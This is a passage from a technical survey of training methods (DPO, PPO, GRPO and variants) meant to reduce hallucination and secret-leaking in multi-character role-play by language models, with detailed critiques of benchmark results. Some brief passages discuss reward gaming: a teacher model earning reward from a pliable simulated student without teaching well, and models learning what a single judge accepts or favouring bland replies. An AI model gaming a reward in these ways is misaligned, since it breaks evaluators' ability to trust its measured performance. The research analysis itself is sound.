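The three models also played out CoSER's multi-character scenes, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged their performances. The average score rose for all three. Character fidelity, the part of the score closest to hallucination, rose from 21.87 to 41.12 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 16.40 to 21.10 for Llama 3.1 8B, but fell from 42.95 to 38.50 for Qwen 2.5 14B. So the model that was best at choosing a character's actions became less faithful when it had to write them, despite the added term. The main results include no run with either loss alone, so they don't show how much the added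 term helped.

### A pair teaches the difference between its replies

The preference pairs in *ERABAL* are the most directly relevant to hallucination. GPT-4 takes a fact from a detailed account of the character, alters it, and writes a question that assumes the altered version. It then writes one reply from the true fact and one from the altered fact. For example, someone might ask Silas, who cannot read, which newspaper he takes on the road. In the preferred reply he says he never learned to read, and in the rejected one he names a newspaper. Both replies can sound equally like Silas, so the main difference for the model to learn is factual.

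The process doesn't always produce a trap. Annotators checked a tenth of the dialogues and found that 80% of the questions implied the altered fact and 74% hid it completely. Training also carries a risk, because the prompt contains only a short description of the character and the model often has to know the true fact already. If it doesn't, the preferred reply trains it to state something unfamiliar, as in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments.

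In *RoleMRC*, many of the rejected replies are correct. They are plain answers or refusals, which the preferred replies rewrite in the character's voice. If Reeve answers a question about cholera from a passage, both replies may be right, but only one sounds like a physician of 1835. Such a pair teaches the model the character's style but provides little training signal for accuracy.

Other dialogues in *RoleMRC* contain conflicting instructions. In one type, the system prompt requires the character to refuse a question he could answer. In another, the character has declined a question and the user insists. He keeps refusing if the passage doesn't contain the answer, but tries to answer if the question is merely outside his expertise. In protective scenes, by contrast, the character stays baffled however long the questioning continues. A Reeve trained on both kinds of dialogue might be puzzled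 by penicillin at first but explain it when pressed.

A preference pair cannot correct an error that both replies share. Suppose both begin "Wellington won at Waterloo in 1805". Those words have the same probability in each reply, so the subtraction removes them completely from the loss. If the error comes after the replies diverge, it cancels only in part, but the pair still gives no clear signal against it. Adding the SFT term makes the problem worse, because that term trains the model on every word of the preferred reply, including "1805".

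### Preferring whole conversations

Writing a true and a false reply for each scene requires a lot of control over the data. An easier method is to have several models act out the same scene and a judge pick the best performance.

In *PersonaArena*, Shi, Lian and colleagues (2026) did this with scenes from everyday life. They drew 1,000 profiles of ordinary people from blog posts and placed each protagonist among two or three other characters. Three language models scored each conversation on eight qualities, and GPT-4o-mini settled large disagreements. The researchers split the 50 highest-scoring conversations into 1,228 examples for SFT on Qwen3-8B. For DPO, they split the 50 pairs of conversations with the widest score gaps into 665 pairs of lines.

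The judges score complete conversations, so a line is apparently preferred mainly because its conversation scored higher. A false line in a lively scene could then become an example to follow.

The set-up also favours invention. The dialogue prompt requires every line to contain a new factual detail or a question. In one scene, Emma Butler meets a former love, Henry, in her garden. In GPT-5.1's version, she asks whether he ever read the letter she left with his sister, while in Qwen3-1.7B's she asks whether she is being too quiet about her past. Shi and colleagues rate the first reply highly, partly for its specific plot element. However, the published description of Emma mentions only a past romance and unresolved issues, not a letter.

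The letter makes a better story, and it contradicts nothing so far. But Emma has now made a claim about Henry's sister that Henry may deny and that Emma has to remember. In a game with a fixed plot, the claim could be false. When a judge prefers the vivid reply, DPO makes invention more likely and the plainer reply less likely, even if the plainer reply is accurate.

*DynSess* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also compares stretches of conversation, but the two stretches in each pair share the same opening. A character talks to a simulated user, and two models drawn from a pool of five each continue the conversation for ten turns. Gemini 3 Flash scores both continuations, and the software keeps the better one and repeats the process until the conversation has 50 turns. With 2,000 personas, this produced conversations for SFT and 6,000 preference pairs.

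Longer pairs can expose faults that show only over several turns. A character who ends every reply with a question looks attentive in any one turn but mechanical over ten. Some hallucinations are also missed when each turn is judged alone, such as when Silas says he came from Leeds and later says Durham.

The loss uses ten-turn continuations instead of single replies and counts only the character's own words. The drawback is that it doesn't isolate the faulty reply. If Silas contradicts himself once and loses the comparison for it, training makes all ten of his replies less likely, including the accurate ones.

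### Scores before and after

The table shows one result for each of these four ways of making pairs. The scores are on different scales, so only changes within a column are meaningful.

| | *ERABAL* | *RoleMRC* | Shi and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
| Speakers | 2 | 2 | 3 or 4 | 2 |
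| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Three language models and an arbiter | Three people |
| Score | Declining unknown questions | Keeping the role's style | Average of eight qualities, untrained model = 100 | Role consistency, out of 5 |
| Before training | 0.77 | – | 100 | – |
| After SFT | 0.85 | about 70% | 122 | 3.52 |
| After DPO | 0.89 | 97% | 128 | 3.30 with single replies, 3.56 with ten-turn pairs |
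| Was hallucination measured? | Partly, through refusals and knowledge of the role | Partly, through a knowledge-boundary score | Only as one of the eight qualities | Not separately |

In *ERABAL*, SFT produced most of the improvement. Mistral's score for accurate knowledge about its role rose from 5.17 to 6.39 after SFT and only to 6.45 after DPO. Role consistency, measured by asking GPT-4 to guess which of four characters gave a reply, rose from 0.73 to 0.92 and then 0.93. DPO contributed more to declining questions outside the role's knowledge, accounting for a third of Mistral's total gain. The other model, Baichuan2 13B, shows a similar pattern. But DPO was extra training after SFT, and the scores do not show whether more SFT would have done as well.

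The rise in style in *RoleMRC* is to be expected from its preference pairs. DPO also beat SFT on the knowledge-boundary score, which measures whether a character answers what he should and declines what he shouldn't, and the Llama model got 74.67% of those cases right. But its BLEU score against the reference replies fell from 0.178 after SFT to 0.106 after DPO. DPO may have made the reference replies less likely, an effect *ACTOR* warns of. The drop could also come from the data, because half of the preference pairs were general ones whose replies averaged about 200 words, several times the length of the role-play replies.

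DPO also made the models slightly worse at following instructions over several turns. The researchers tried to undo this by slightly weakening the neurons whose activity had changed most. Accuracy on those instructions rose from 90.5% to 92.0%, but accuracy on conflicts between instructions dropped from 83.3% to 73.8%.

Shi and colleagues' study comes closest to multi-role dialogue and compares the same model at all three stages. DPO's gains over SFT were mostly in richness of interaction (15.7%) and adaptability (14.7%). The average gain across all eight qualities was 5.2%, which leaves an average of roughly 2% for the other six, including knowledge accuracy. Preference pairs that mainly reward livelier lines would likely produce this pattern.

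The gains carried over to tests by other developers. On PersonaGym, which questions a model in character, the score rose from 3.66 to 3.88 after SFT and 4.09 after DPO. Its persona-consistency component rose from 3.75 to 3.88 after SFT and 4.25 after DPO. On RoleBench, the SFT model won 28.6% of comparisons, the DPO model won 37.1%, and the untuned model won none. Those percentages match 10 and 13 wins out of 35, so DPO's lead over SFT on RoleBench may come from three replies.

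The comparison by Zhang and colleagues is the most useful for judging DPO itself, because all versions start from the same fine-tuned model and people rated the results without knowing which model wrote them. Ordinary DPO on single replies lowered people's ratings of role consistency from 3.52 to 3.30 and of contextual coherence, which covers forgotten information and contradictions, from 3.26 to 3.16. Gemini 3 Flash's scores did not fall. They stayed at 4.80 for role consistency and rose from 4.01 to 4.11 for coherence. DPO on ten-turn pairs slightly raised people's ratings of both, from 3.52 to 3.56 for role consistency and from 3.26 to 3.34 for coherence.

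These are small differences on a five-point scale, and the researchers had calibrated the judge against human ratings. If they had used only that judge, they would have reported that DPO on single replies did not harm consistency and improved coherence. The other three studies in the table rely on language models for their scores.

### A role's values against general norms

Playing a character faithfully sometimes requires a model to do what general post-training discourages. Silas's lie about the letter protects Agnes, but a model trained to be honest might have him confess. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song et al., 2026) studies conflicts of this kind with 23,871 short dilemmas. In each, the model plays one character, chooses between two actions and gives a reason, with no conversation or second speaker.

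A language model sorts the answers by whether they follow the role's values or general norms, and by whether they weigh the other side. The main score is the share that choose the role's values:

decision bias ratio = (RF + RC) / (RF + RC + AC + AF),

where RF and RC count choices for the role, without and with weighing the other side, and AF and AC count the same for general norms. Of 17 models, 12 sided with general norms more often than with the role. The ratio ran from 0.13 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.59 for GPT-4.1, and making the dilemmas harder barely changed it.

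Lai and colleagues ran SFT on answers that followed the role. For DPO, they paired such answers, as the preferred ones, with rejected answers that followed general norms. The ratio then rose in all eight role categories for both models they trained, Qwen 2.5 7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

It is less certain that the models learned to follow their profiles. GPT-4o listed the norms that apply to a scenario, then used the profile to derive values that directly oppose them. In one scenario, a trade compliance officer must decide whether to report a minor violation when reporting it would delay an urgent shipment. Putting the shipment first presumably counts as faithful to the role, although reporting violations is the officer's job. Of the 7,957 sets of dilemmas, 2,528 went to a group leader because at least one of the four annotators did not find the conflict clear.

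Because the preferred answer always goes against the norm, a model could raise its ratio by learning to choose against norms regardless of the character's profile. Dilemmas in which the character's values agree with the norm would show whether a model does this.

Lai and colleagues did not measure hallucination while the models were in character, but they checked for side effects with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Qwen's score fell from 0.656 to 0.626 after SFT and 0.624 after DPO, while Llama's barely changed. This is weak evidence that training a model to put its role before general norms can make it less accurate out of character. The drop appeared in only one of the two models and was about the same after DPO as after SFT.

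### Loyalty and secrets

None of the six studies tests DPO on errors that depend on a character's relationships or on secrets that one character has not heard. *ERABAL* comes close to the first by training characters to correct a false assumption. But the person asking is always a user with no relationship to the character, so the preference pairs cannot show whether Silas would correct Agnes as readily as he corrects Reeve.

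Preference pairs for loyalty would need to include the same claim from a friend and from an enemy, with the accurate reply preferred both times. Some of the claims would also need to be true. If every claim in the training data is false, the preferred reply is always to disagree, and role-play training already tends to make characters dispute true claims.

One of the hand-picked examples in *ACTOR* involves a confidence. Someone asks a woman about another person's visits, and she promises to tell in the untrained model's response but promises not to in the trained model's. She knows the information, so her choice is about discretion, as Silas's is. Reeve's situation is different because he never heard the whisper. The prompts in *ACTOR* are also built to contain only what the character could know at that moment, so they include nothing that a character like Reeve could leak.

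A developer could teach the difference by using the same two replies in two preference pairs. In Reeve's version of the scene, "Look under the flour bin" is the rejected reply and a question about the letter is the preferred one. In a second version, Silas is alone with Agnes, who has forgotten where she put the letter, and the preferences are reversed. A model that only made the flour bin reply less likely in every scene would lower its loss on the first pair and raise it on the second. It could lower both losses only by using the record of who heard what.

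## Reinforcement learning with consistency and character rewards

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from replies it generates during training, so it can unlearn mistakes that nobody anticipated, as long as those mistakes lower its reward. Preference pairs can correct only mistakes that a person or a model wrote down before training began. Role-play researchers have based rewards on agreement with the character's profile, overlap with a reference reply, and a language model's rating of the role-play.

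### Training the simulated person

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai and colleagues had two models talk to each other. One played a therapist, a teacher or a chat partner, and the other played a patient, a student or a second chat partner with a detailed profile. Developers usually train the therapist or teacher and leave the simulated person unchanged. Abdulhai and colleagues instead trained the simulated person, rewarding responses that agreed with its profile, because an unreliable simulated person can spoil the training of any model that talks to it. In earlier work, for example, a simulated student was so easily persuaded to change its learning style that the teacher model could earn its reward without teaching well.

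Simulated patients have a similar fault. A model playing someone with depression often recovers after a few turns. The paper partly attributes this to general post-training, which makes assistants cheerful by pushing them to be helpful.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 39,000 lines of conversation from three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B), then trained it further with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard RL algorithm. During PPO, the model plays the simulated person through whole conversations, and a judge, Llama 3.1 70B, scores its lines. A second network learns to predict the expected reward at each point. PPO makes lines more likely if they score above this prediction and less likely if they score below it, and limits how much each update can change the model.

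### Three measures of consistency

All three measures use a judge's verdict J(x, y), which is 1 if y is consistent with x and 0 if it isn't. *Prompt-to-line consistency* compares each of a character's T lines with the profile:

prompt-to-line = (1 / T) × Σ J(profile, line t).

*Line-to-line consistency* compares each line after the first with everything the character said before:

line-to-line = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ minᵢ J(line i, line t),

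where i runs over the earlier lines. Because of the minimum, a line fails if it conflicts with even one of them.

*Question-and-answer consistency* uses K questions about the profile, which the character answers again after every line:

question-and-answer = (1 / (T × K)) × Σ Σ J(correct answer k, answer k after line t).

The judge writes five multiple-choice questions for each profile. The character still has the profile in its prompt when it answers, so it can get a question right even if it has just said the opposite in conversation.

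Suppose Silas, the coachman who cannot read, says five things at the inn.

| Silas's line | Fits the profile? | Fits his earlier lines? |
|---|---|---|
| "I drove in from Leeds this morning." | 1 | – |
| "The horses are worn out." | 1 | 1 |
| "I read in the paper that the north road is shut." | 0 | 1 |
| "We'll not leave before Thursday." | 1 | 1 |
| "It was dry when I set off from Durham this morning." | 1 | 0 |

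His prompt-to-line score is (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.8. His line-to-line score is 3 / 4 = 0.75, which excludes the first line because it has no earlier line to conflict with. If he also gave the wrong answer when asked whether he can read after each of the last three lines, he would get 22 of 25 answers right, for a question-and-answer score of 0.88.

Each measure detects an error that another misses. Only the line-to-line score detects the Durham error, because the profile doesn't record where Silas came from. That score misses the newspaper error because nothing he said earlier rules out his reading one.

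Line-to-line consistency can also reward a character for sticking to a false story. In one published conversation, a character named Ethan, whose profile places him in Wisconsin, working for a brewery, introduces himself as a search-and-rescue worker from the Pacific Northwest. His next line describes a cliffside rescue, which agrees perfectly with his introduction. As conversations grew longer, Llama's and Mistral's prompt-to-line scores gradually fell while their line-to-line scores rose. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute this to characters sticking to false stories, and therefore chose prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. It also takes less computation, and they judged that it matched human opinion best.

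### Results by task

The researchers ran 40 new conversations for each task after training and reported prompt-to-line consistency. The table also includes KTO, a method that learns from existing lines marked as good or bad.

| Prompt-to-line consistency | Untrained | SFT | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chat | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
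| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

PPO scored highest on every task, but its advantage over supervised fine-tuning (SFT) ranged from almost none to large. In open-ended chat, SFT had already removed nearly all the inconsistency. On the patient task, SFT made the model less consistent, while PPO raised its score far above the starting point.

SFT was a weak baseline here because its training data included inconsistent lines. Abdulhai and colleagues trained it on the full set of conversations, in which the patients played by Llama had scored only 0.657. SFT on only the lines the judge had approved would be a stronger baseline, and would show how much of PPO's gain requires RL and how much comes from using the judge's verdicts at all. Using the verdicts isn't enough by itself, since KTO used them and did badly with students and patients.

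According to the abstract, the method reduces inconsistency by over 55%. The paper does not show how this number was calculated, and the table shows larger reductions. Inconsistency fell by 95% in open-ended chat (from 0.381 to 0.019), 97% for students and 72% for patients. The abstract's figure may come from the relative increase in consistency in open-ended chat, which was 58.5%.

Conversation length mattered most in the patient role. The untrained model's score as a patient fell from 0.738 in 10-line conversations to 0.571 in 60-line ones. After PPO, the score still fell with length, from 0.953 to 0.877. The paper describes consistency after PPO as stable or improving with length, which is true of the other two tasks but not this one. Larger models without this training also scored lowest as patients. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.639 and Qwen3 32B scored 0.459, although both scored above 0.94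 as students and chat partners.

The PPO model performed about as well as the original on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions, so the training doesn't seem to have damaged its other abilities.

### The same judge for training and testing

Llama 3.1 70B provided both the training reward and the evaluation scores by answering the same question about the same kind of line. The published scores therefore cannot show how much of the gain comes from the trained model learning what this judge happens to accept.

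Human ratings give some support for the judge's prompt-to-line verdicts. The verdicts matched people's ratings 75% of the time in open-ended chat, 90% for students and 88% for patients, whereas people agreed with one another only 71% to 75% of the time. The paper's text and tables give different averages for agreement beyond chance, but in both, agreement is higher between the judge and people than among people. This is a low bar, because people often disagree about what counts as consistent.

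This check matters less after training than before it, because RL optimizes for whatever the judge rewards. Errors the judge misses can become common in the trained model's lines even if they were rare in the original model's. Of the 75 questions raters were asked, 30 concerned trained models. Abdulhai and colleagues report that people's ratings support the improvement, but they don't publish separate ratings for the trained and untrained models.

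The published conversations also contain judging errors. In one, a college student's profile says he learns by linking ideas from different subjects, and he does so in all five of his lines. The judge's explanations accept every line, but three explanations end in "YES", which in this prompt means the line contradicts the profile, so the student scores 0.4 instead of 1.0. If such errors are common, the untrained student's score of 0.824 is too low, and some of the gain may come from writing lines that don't confuse the judge.

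The judge also makes an error because it sees only one line at a time. In his third line, Ethan says he has worked with "the non-profit" for more than five years. In context, this means the invented rescue organisation, but on its own the line is plausible for an environmentalist from Wisconsin, so the judge accepts it. This kind of reward penalises the start of a false story more reliably than its continuation.

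A consistency reward can also favor saying little. A character called Anaís gets a perfect score for five lines that all say, in slightly different words, that food brings people together. Her lines contain no contradictions because they make so few claims. The paper reports a similar trade-off before training: Llama's conversations were more varied than Mistral's but less consistent. GPT-4o-mini rated the patients' conversations after PPO at only 35% for informativeness and 40% for adaptivity, but without ratings of the untrained patients, it is unclear whether PPO caused the low ratings.

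Different judges, human ratings before and after training, and the two unused consistency measures would all make the result more convincing. So would new profiles, since the researchers tested the trained models with existing ones. Even then, a perfect prompt-to-line score would leave several hallucinations undetected. Suppose Dr Reeve's profile says that he is a well-read physician waiting for the snow to clear, and he says:

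- "Wellington won at Waterloo in 1805."
- "Look under the flour bin for the letter."
- "I shall leave once the snow clears."

All three lines fit the profile and none contradicts another, so prompt-to-line and line-to-line consistency are both 1.0. But the first line gives a false date, and the second reveals a secret he never heard. Questions about his profession or travel plans would expose neither error. A judge could catch the date only by checking facts outside the profile, and the secret only by knowing who was present when Agnes whispered.

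The line-to-line measure would also penalise some good acting. If Silas tells Agnes that he will guard the letter and later tells Reeve that he has never seen one, he contradicts himself on purpose. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their reward, which treats a person's identity as fixed, so a patient who gets better for a believable reason could lose points.

### Comparing several replies to one prompt

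Newer role-play studies mostly use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which drops PPO's second network. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, a reward scores them, and the software compares each score with the group's average:

advantage of reply i = (reward of reply i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose the model writes four replies for Reeve, with rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.28, so the advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first reply more likely and the last less likely. A limit on each update and a penalty for drifting from the starting model keep the changes small.

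Because training compares the replies only with each other, the best reply in a bad group still gains probability. If all four replies send Reeve to the flour bin, training favours the most stylish one.

### Rewards from labels and reference replies

*Character-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards that software can check, to avoid relying on a judge's opinion. Before each reply, the model reasons privately about what deserves attention. It chooses from ten labels, including knowledge, memory, worldview, emotion and style, and then describes the relevant detail. The reward depends on whether the label is right, how much the wording of the description overlaps with a stored description, and how much the final reply overlaps with a reference reply.

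In one example, Xiaoming, a young trader in Vietnam, has told the user that she never gets a holiday. The user then asks why she has no time, assuming her work is flexible. A good answer requires the "memory" label and the detail about holidays. A model trained with another RL method agreed that her business was flexible, while one trained with these rewards and the later refinements described below repeated that she had no holidays and worked every day.

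Software can check word overlap exactly, but overlap is a poor measure of truth. If the reference reply is "Wellington won at Waterloo in 1815," Reeve's version with 1805 matches five of the six words. "The Duke beat Bonaparte there in 1815" is true, but only two of its seven words match. A reward that counted single words would score the false reply higher.

Even so, the reference replies seem to have helped with facts. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 650 examples from CharacterBench, a benchmark of 22,859 examples that scores role-play on qualities such as factual accuracy, memory and staying within the character's knowledge. The model's score for factual accuracy rose from 2.356 to 2.688, whereas SFT lowered it to 2.165. Without the reference reward, the score was only 2.300, slightly below the untrained model's, so naming the right subject for attention did not improve accuracy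 unless training also rewarded resemblance to a good answer.

*CRPO* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds on these rewards with three changes to GRPO. The first separates task rewards from style rewards. CRPO compares each reply's task reward with those of the other replies in its group, as GRPO normally does, but compares its style reward with the character's past average. When all the replies in a group are bland, they all score badly on style, and the least bland one is not treated as a success.

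Another change adds to every group a reply written without the character's profile, as an example for the model to move away from. The last change weakens an update when the model can barely distinguish the character's reply from a generic one, and lets the model move further from its starting point for characters that are harder to learn.

### Facts, memory and knowledge boundaries

The *CRPO* paper compares these methods with SFT, PPO and plain GRPO, starting from the same models. CharacterBench tests conversations between a user and one character, so the results don't cover group conversation. Each cell gives the score for Qwen3 8B, then for Llama 3.2 3B. Higher scores are better.

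| Qwen3 8B / Llama 3.2 3B | Factual accuracy | Memory | Knowledge boundary | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.400 / 2.088 | 3.594 / 3.588 | 3.758 / 3.892 | 3.445 / 2.890 |
| SFT | 2.219 / 2.063 | 4.025 / 3.606 | 3.925 / 3.892 | 3.030 / 3.350 |
| PPO | 2.244 / 2.750 | 4.306 / 3.888 | 4.200 / 4.108 | 3.335 / 2.220 |
| GRPO | 2.456 / 2.238 | 3.913 / 4.350 | 4.125 / 4.067 | 3.405 / 2.925 |
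| Character-R1 | 2.488 / 2.144 | 4.294 / 4.275 | 4.175 / 3.983 | 3.145 / 2.940 |
| CRPO | 2.581 / 2.113 | 4.525 / 4.356 | 4.308 / 4.175 | 3.300 / 2.750 |

The memory score improved most. All four RL methods in the table raised it for both models, and CRPO raised it by 0.93 points for Qwen3 and 0.77 for Llama. The knowledge-boundary score also rose in every case, but by less than the memory score except under plain GRPO with Qwen3. CRPO lowered the scores for human-likeness and for how engaging the character was in both models, so a livelier style alone doesn't explain these gains.

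CRPO improved factual accuracy by 0.18 points for Qwen3 and by almost nothing for Llama. It scored 0.125 points higher than plain GRPO with Qwen3 and 0.125 lower with Llama. Tang and colleagues say that CRPO achieves the highest knowledge scores and significantly reduces hallucination compared with SFT. That is true for Qwen3, at least among the trained versions, although one GRPO variant came within 0.007 points in factual accuracy. For Llama, CRPO beat SFT by only 0.05 points in factual accuracy, and PPO did far better than either.

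Llama trained with PPO had the highest factual accuracy of any Llama version, but its human-likeness fell from 2.890 to 2.220 and its engagement score from 3.320 to 2.405. The model may have learned plain, assistant-like replies that stated facts well but portrayed characters poorly. PPO did not have the same effect on Qwen3, whose accuracy fell, and the table doesn't include variation between runs, so the Llama result could also be an accident of one training run.

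Memory and facts probably differ because of where the answer is stored. If Xiaoming has said she has no holidays, those words are in the prompt, and training only has to teach the model to use them. A fact about the world has to be in the model's weights already, and 650 examples can hardly add many. The SFT results also fit this explanation. In these two models and in Qwen2.5 7B, SFT improved memory and lowered factual accuracy, though both changes were tiny for Llama.

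Separating task and style rewards seems to matter more for hallucination than adjusting the training strength, which Tang and colleagues credit with keeping characters inside their knowledge boundary. Removing the adjustable strength from Qwen3's training lowered the boundary score by 0.055 and factual accuracy by 0.028. Removing the reward separation lowered them by 0.241 and 0.087, and lowered memory by more than twice as much as removing the adjustable strength did. The separation may help because it stops an entertaining reply from making up for an inaccurate one.

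CharacterBench somewhat favours all these methods, because the ten attention labels correspond to the qualities it scores. Character-R1 and CRPO therefore train on recognising which quality an example tests. A player in a game won't ask questions designed to test a single quality. Training on the labels may still build a useful habit, but a score on the same benchmark can't show how much of the gain comes from the match between the labels and the scored qualities.

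Results on another benchmark, SocialBench, are valuable because neither method was trained on it. On its multiple-choice questions about a character's background, CRPO raised Llama's score from 0.735 to 0.855, compared with 0.796 for plain GRPO and 0.747 for SFT. On memory of long conversations, it raised the score from 0.504 to 0.690, compared with 0.622 for GRPO and 0.494 for SFT. Two other RL methods matched CRPO on memory and came within 0.004 points on background knowledge, so the benefit doesn't depend on CRPO's particular design. A model that chooses the right answer may still not give it in conversation, as the gap between recognising a boundary and respecting it showed.

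Four graduate students also preferred CRPO when they compared conversations without knowing which model had produced them. They counted a model as the winner only if it was better in both knowledge and style. This rule prevents a stylish but inaccurate model from winning, but the results don't show whether knowledge or style improved.

### A judge's reward in scenes with several characters

Xu and colleagues used a language-model judge and tested their models on CoSER, where several characters share a scene. Their reward consists of a check of the reply's format, a score for the private reasoning and a score for the reply. The judge rates the reply on conversational ability, consistency with the character, interaction with others and how well it moves the story forward.

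Plain GRPO cannot easily discourage the stock phrases that kept appearing in these models' replies, because it gives every word in a successful reply the same credit. *Role-aware policy optimisation* (RAPO), the method that Xu and colleagues propose, gives more credit to words that depend on the profile. At each position, the software measures how uncertain the model is about the next token with the profile in its prompt and without it:

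s = uncertainty without the profile − uncertainty with the profile.

If the profile makes no difference, s is close to zero and the token gets the usual weight of 1. If s is large, whether positive or negative, the token counts for more in a reply that scores above the group's average and for less in one that scores below it. Suppose Silas says, "Aye, the road is a ruin." The profile probably makes "Aye" much easier to predict and barely affects "the", so "Aye" counts for more than "the" if the reply scores above average.

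Giving such tokens less weight in bad replies protects a character's mannerisms when something else in the reply went wrong, but it could also protect hallucinations. When Silas claims to have read a newspaper, the profile matters most at the word "read", because according to the profile he cannot read. If the judge marks the reply down for that claim, RAPO may weaken the penalty on the word that caused the error. Xu and colleagues accept that a character-specific word can cause an error, but they prefer a lighter penalty so that the model keeps taking risks with the character.

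The table shows CoSER's overall average and its score for character fidelity, which covers more than knowledge. The models trained with RL also received instructions to reason in three steps about the scene, the character's emotions and the character's aims, so the changes in score reflect both the training and the instructions.

| | Overall average | Character fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 42.11 | 35.72 |
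| with GRPO | 45.42 | 34.64 |
| with RAPO | 47.87 | 39.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 41.31 | 37.42 |
| with GRPO | 45.82 | 34.45 |
| with RAPO | 47.74 | 37.50 |
| with SFT on CoSER's data | 49.03 | 45.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 31.69 | 30.22 |
| with GRPO | 43.32 | 35.08 |
| with RAPO | 44.55 | 33.99 |
| with SFT on CoSER's data | 47.59 | 42.82 |

RL raised every model's average score but did not always improve character fidelity. Plain GRPO lowered fidelity in both Qwen models while raising their averages by three to five points. Three other RL methods had the same effect on Qwen2.5 7B, and one cut its fidelity to 28.73. RAPO avoided this drop in Qwen2.5 7B but left fidelity almost unchanged. Most of that model's improvement with RAPO came from human-likeness (33.15 to 44.67) and consistency with the original scene (48.09 to 55.77).

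Fine-tuning on CoSER's novels gave fidelity scores about eight points higher than RL for Qwen2.5 7B and about nine points higher for Llama. Part of this advantage comes from familiarity, because the test suits a model trained on novels, while RAPO's training examples came from other role-play datasets.

Character-R1, CRPO and RAPO all train the model to reason before it speaks. This could be a risk, because Wu and colleagues found more hallucination in thinking mode. CharacterBench suggests that such reasoning can improve memory when the reward directs it to the right detail. RAPO's judge scores the reasoning on how well the model reads the scene, understands the character's emotions and plans a reply. A model playing Reeve could score well on all three by reasoning that Agnes looks frightened, that he wants to help her and that the letter is under the flour bin.

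## Characters that use another's secrets or take another's role

A model can use another character's secret or take another's role only in a dialogue with more than one participant. The main evidence on both errors comes from models that developers had already trained as assistants. It shows how often trained models make these errors, but not whether training made the errors more or less common. Two studies with other aims give some idea of how training affects which role a model speaks in.

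### A scene and its twin

Zhang tested leaks with 480 short scenes. In one, a game character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics said. The model writes the character's answer from a prompt that includes the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character speaks. If the character mentions a mirror, the model may have used information the character could not understand.

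The model could also have guessed. To measure guessing, Zhang gave every scene a twin that differs only in the hidden object and its place:

net use = share of replies naming the scene's own fact − share naming the twin's fact.

Suppose Agnes whispers in one version that the letter is under the flour bin, and in the other that a purse is behind the clock. Dr Reeve is then asked what she said. If 70 of 100 replies name the object or place from their own version and 4 name one from the other version, net use is 70 − 4 = 66 percentage points. If Reeve always suggested looking behind the clock, he would be right in one version and wrong in the other, so his net use would be zero.

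Zhang also ran versions in which the character could hear and understand the speech, and counted how often the character passed it on. This *permitted use* matters because a model that never revealed anything would have a perfect net use of zero.

A program scored the replies by searching for 12 objects, 12 places and their synonyms, so the results don't depend on a language-model judge. Human labels matched the program's on 773 of the 782 replies sampled. Each scene in the first experiment has three or four characters, but the model writes only one line, for one of them. The test therefore covers the information in a multi-role scene but not a long group conversation.

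### Repeating what the character missed

The first experiment tested 11 open-weight models with up to 40 billion parameters. Net use averaged 66.7 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72.2 points for English speech the character couldn't hear. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise of the same form, only 0.3% of replies contained the hidden fact.

These two averages don't show which boundary is harder to keep, because the prompts directly marked unheard speech as inaudible but left the model to infer from the list of languages that a character couldn't understand foreign speech. When Zhang marked both directly, unheard speech leaked 27.1 points more than foreign speech.

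Characters often revealed the secret without being asked for it. With foreign speech, net use was 52.7 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught what the speakers said, compared with 81.7 points when the companion asked what they had said.

Misreading the scene explains little of this leakage. Zhang separately asked each model, out of character, whether the character could hear and understand the speech. For foreign speech, ten of the 11 models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes, and in the scenes they got right, net use was still 68.4 points. Some replies contradict themselves. In one, the character mentions an envelope, complains of not understanding a word, and adds that it was something about the parking lot. For unheard speech, however, two models often misread the scene, which explains part of their leakage.

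A second experiment used invented characters and added hidden actions and private messages. Net use was 60.6 points for the actions and 72.0 for the messages. Zhang also had characters in four models choose between two places to search, and they were 49 to 63 points more likely to search a place when the hidden object was moved there. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in survey respondents who denied knowing a product but rated it as if they knew it. The effect is much larger in Zhang's experiments, where the knowledge comes from the prompt instead of the weights.

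Larger models often leaked more. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, net use for foreign speech rose from 13.9 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 82.7 at 9 billion. In Google's Gemma 4 family, it rose from 12.8 points in the smallest version to 69.7 at 12 billion parameters, then fell to 45.7 at 31 billion. The smallest models may leak less because they understand less of the speech, so these increases don't show that larger models have a weaker tendency to keep within the boundary.

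Letting a model think before it answered rarely helped. Across seven models, average net use rose by 0.8 points for foreign speech and fell by 8.5 points for unheard speech. The fall was almost entirely due to Qwen3.8-27B, which dropped from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse with foreign speech, as its net use rose from 63 to 89. Its private reasoning sometimes included the fact that the character didn't know the language, but its reply still gave the wallet's location.

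Zhang suggests that the habit comes from fiction, where narrators often translate foreign speech for the reader and report what the characters miss. In support, models leaked nearly as much when the prompt asked them to write the line as the scene's author. But that result doesn't show where the habit came from. Testing a pretrained model and the assistant built from it on the same twin scenes would show whether the leak existed before post-training.

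### Models that keep the secret

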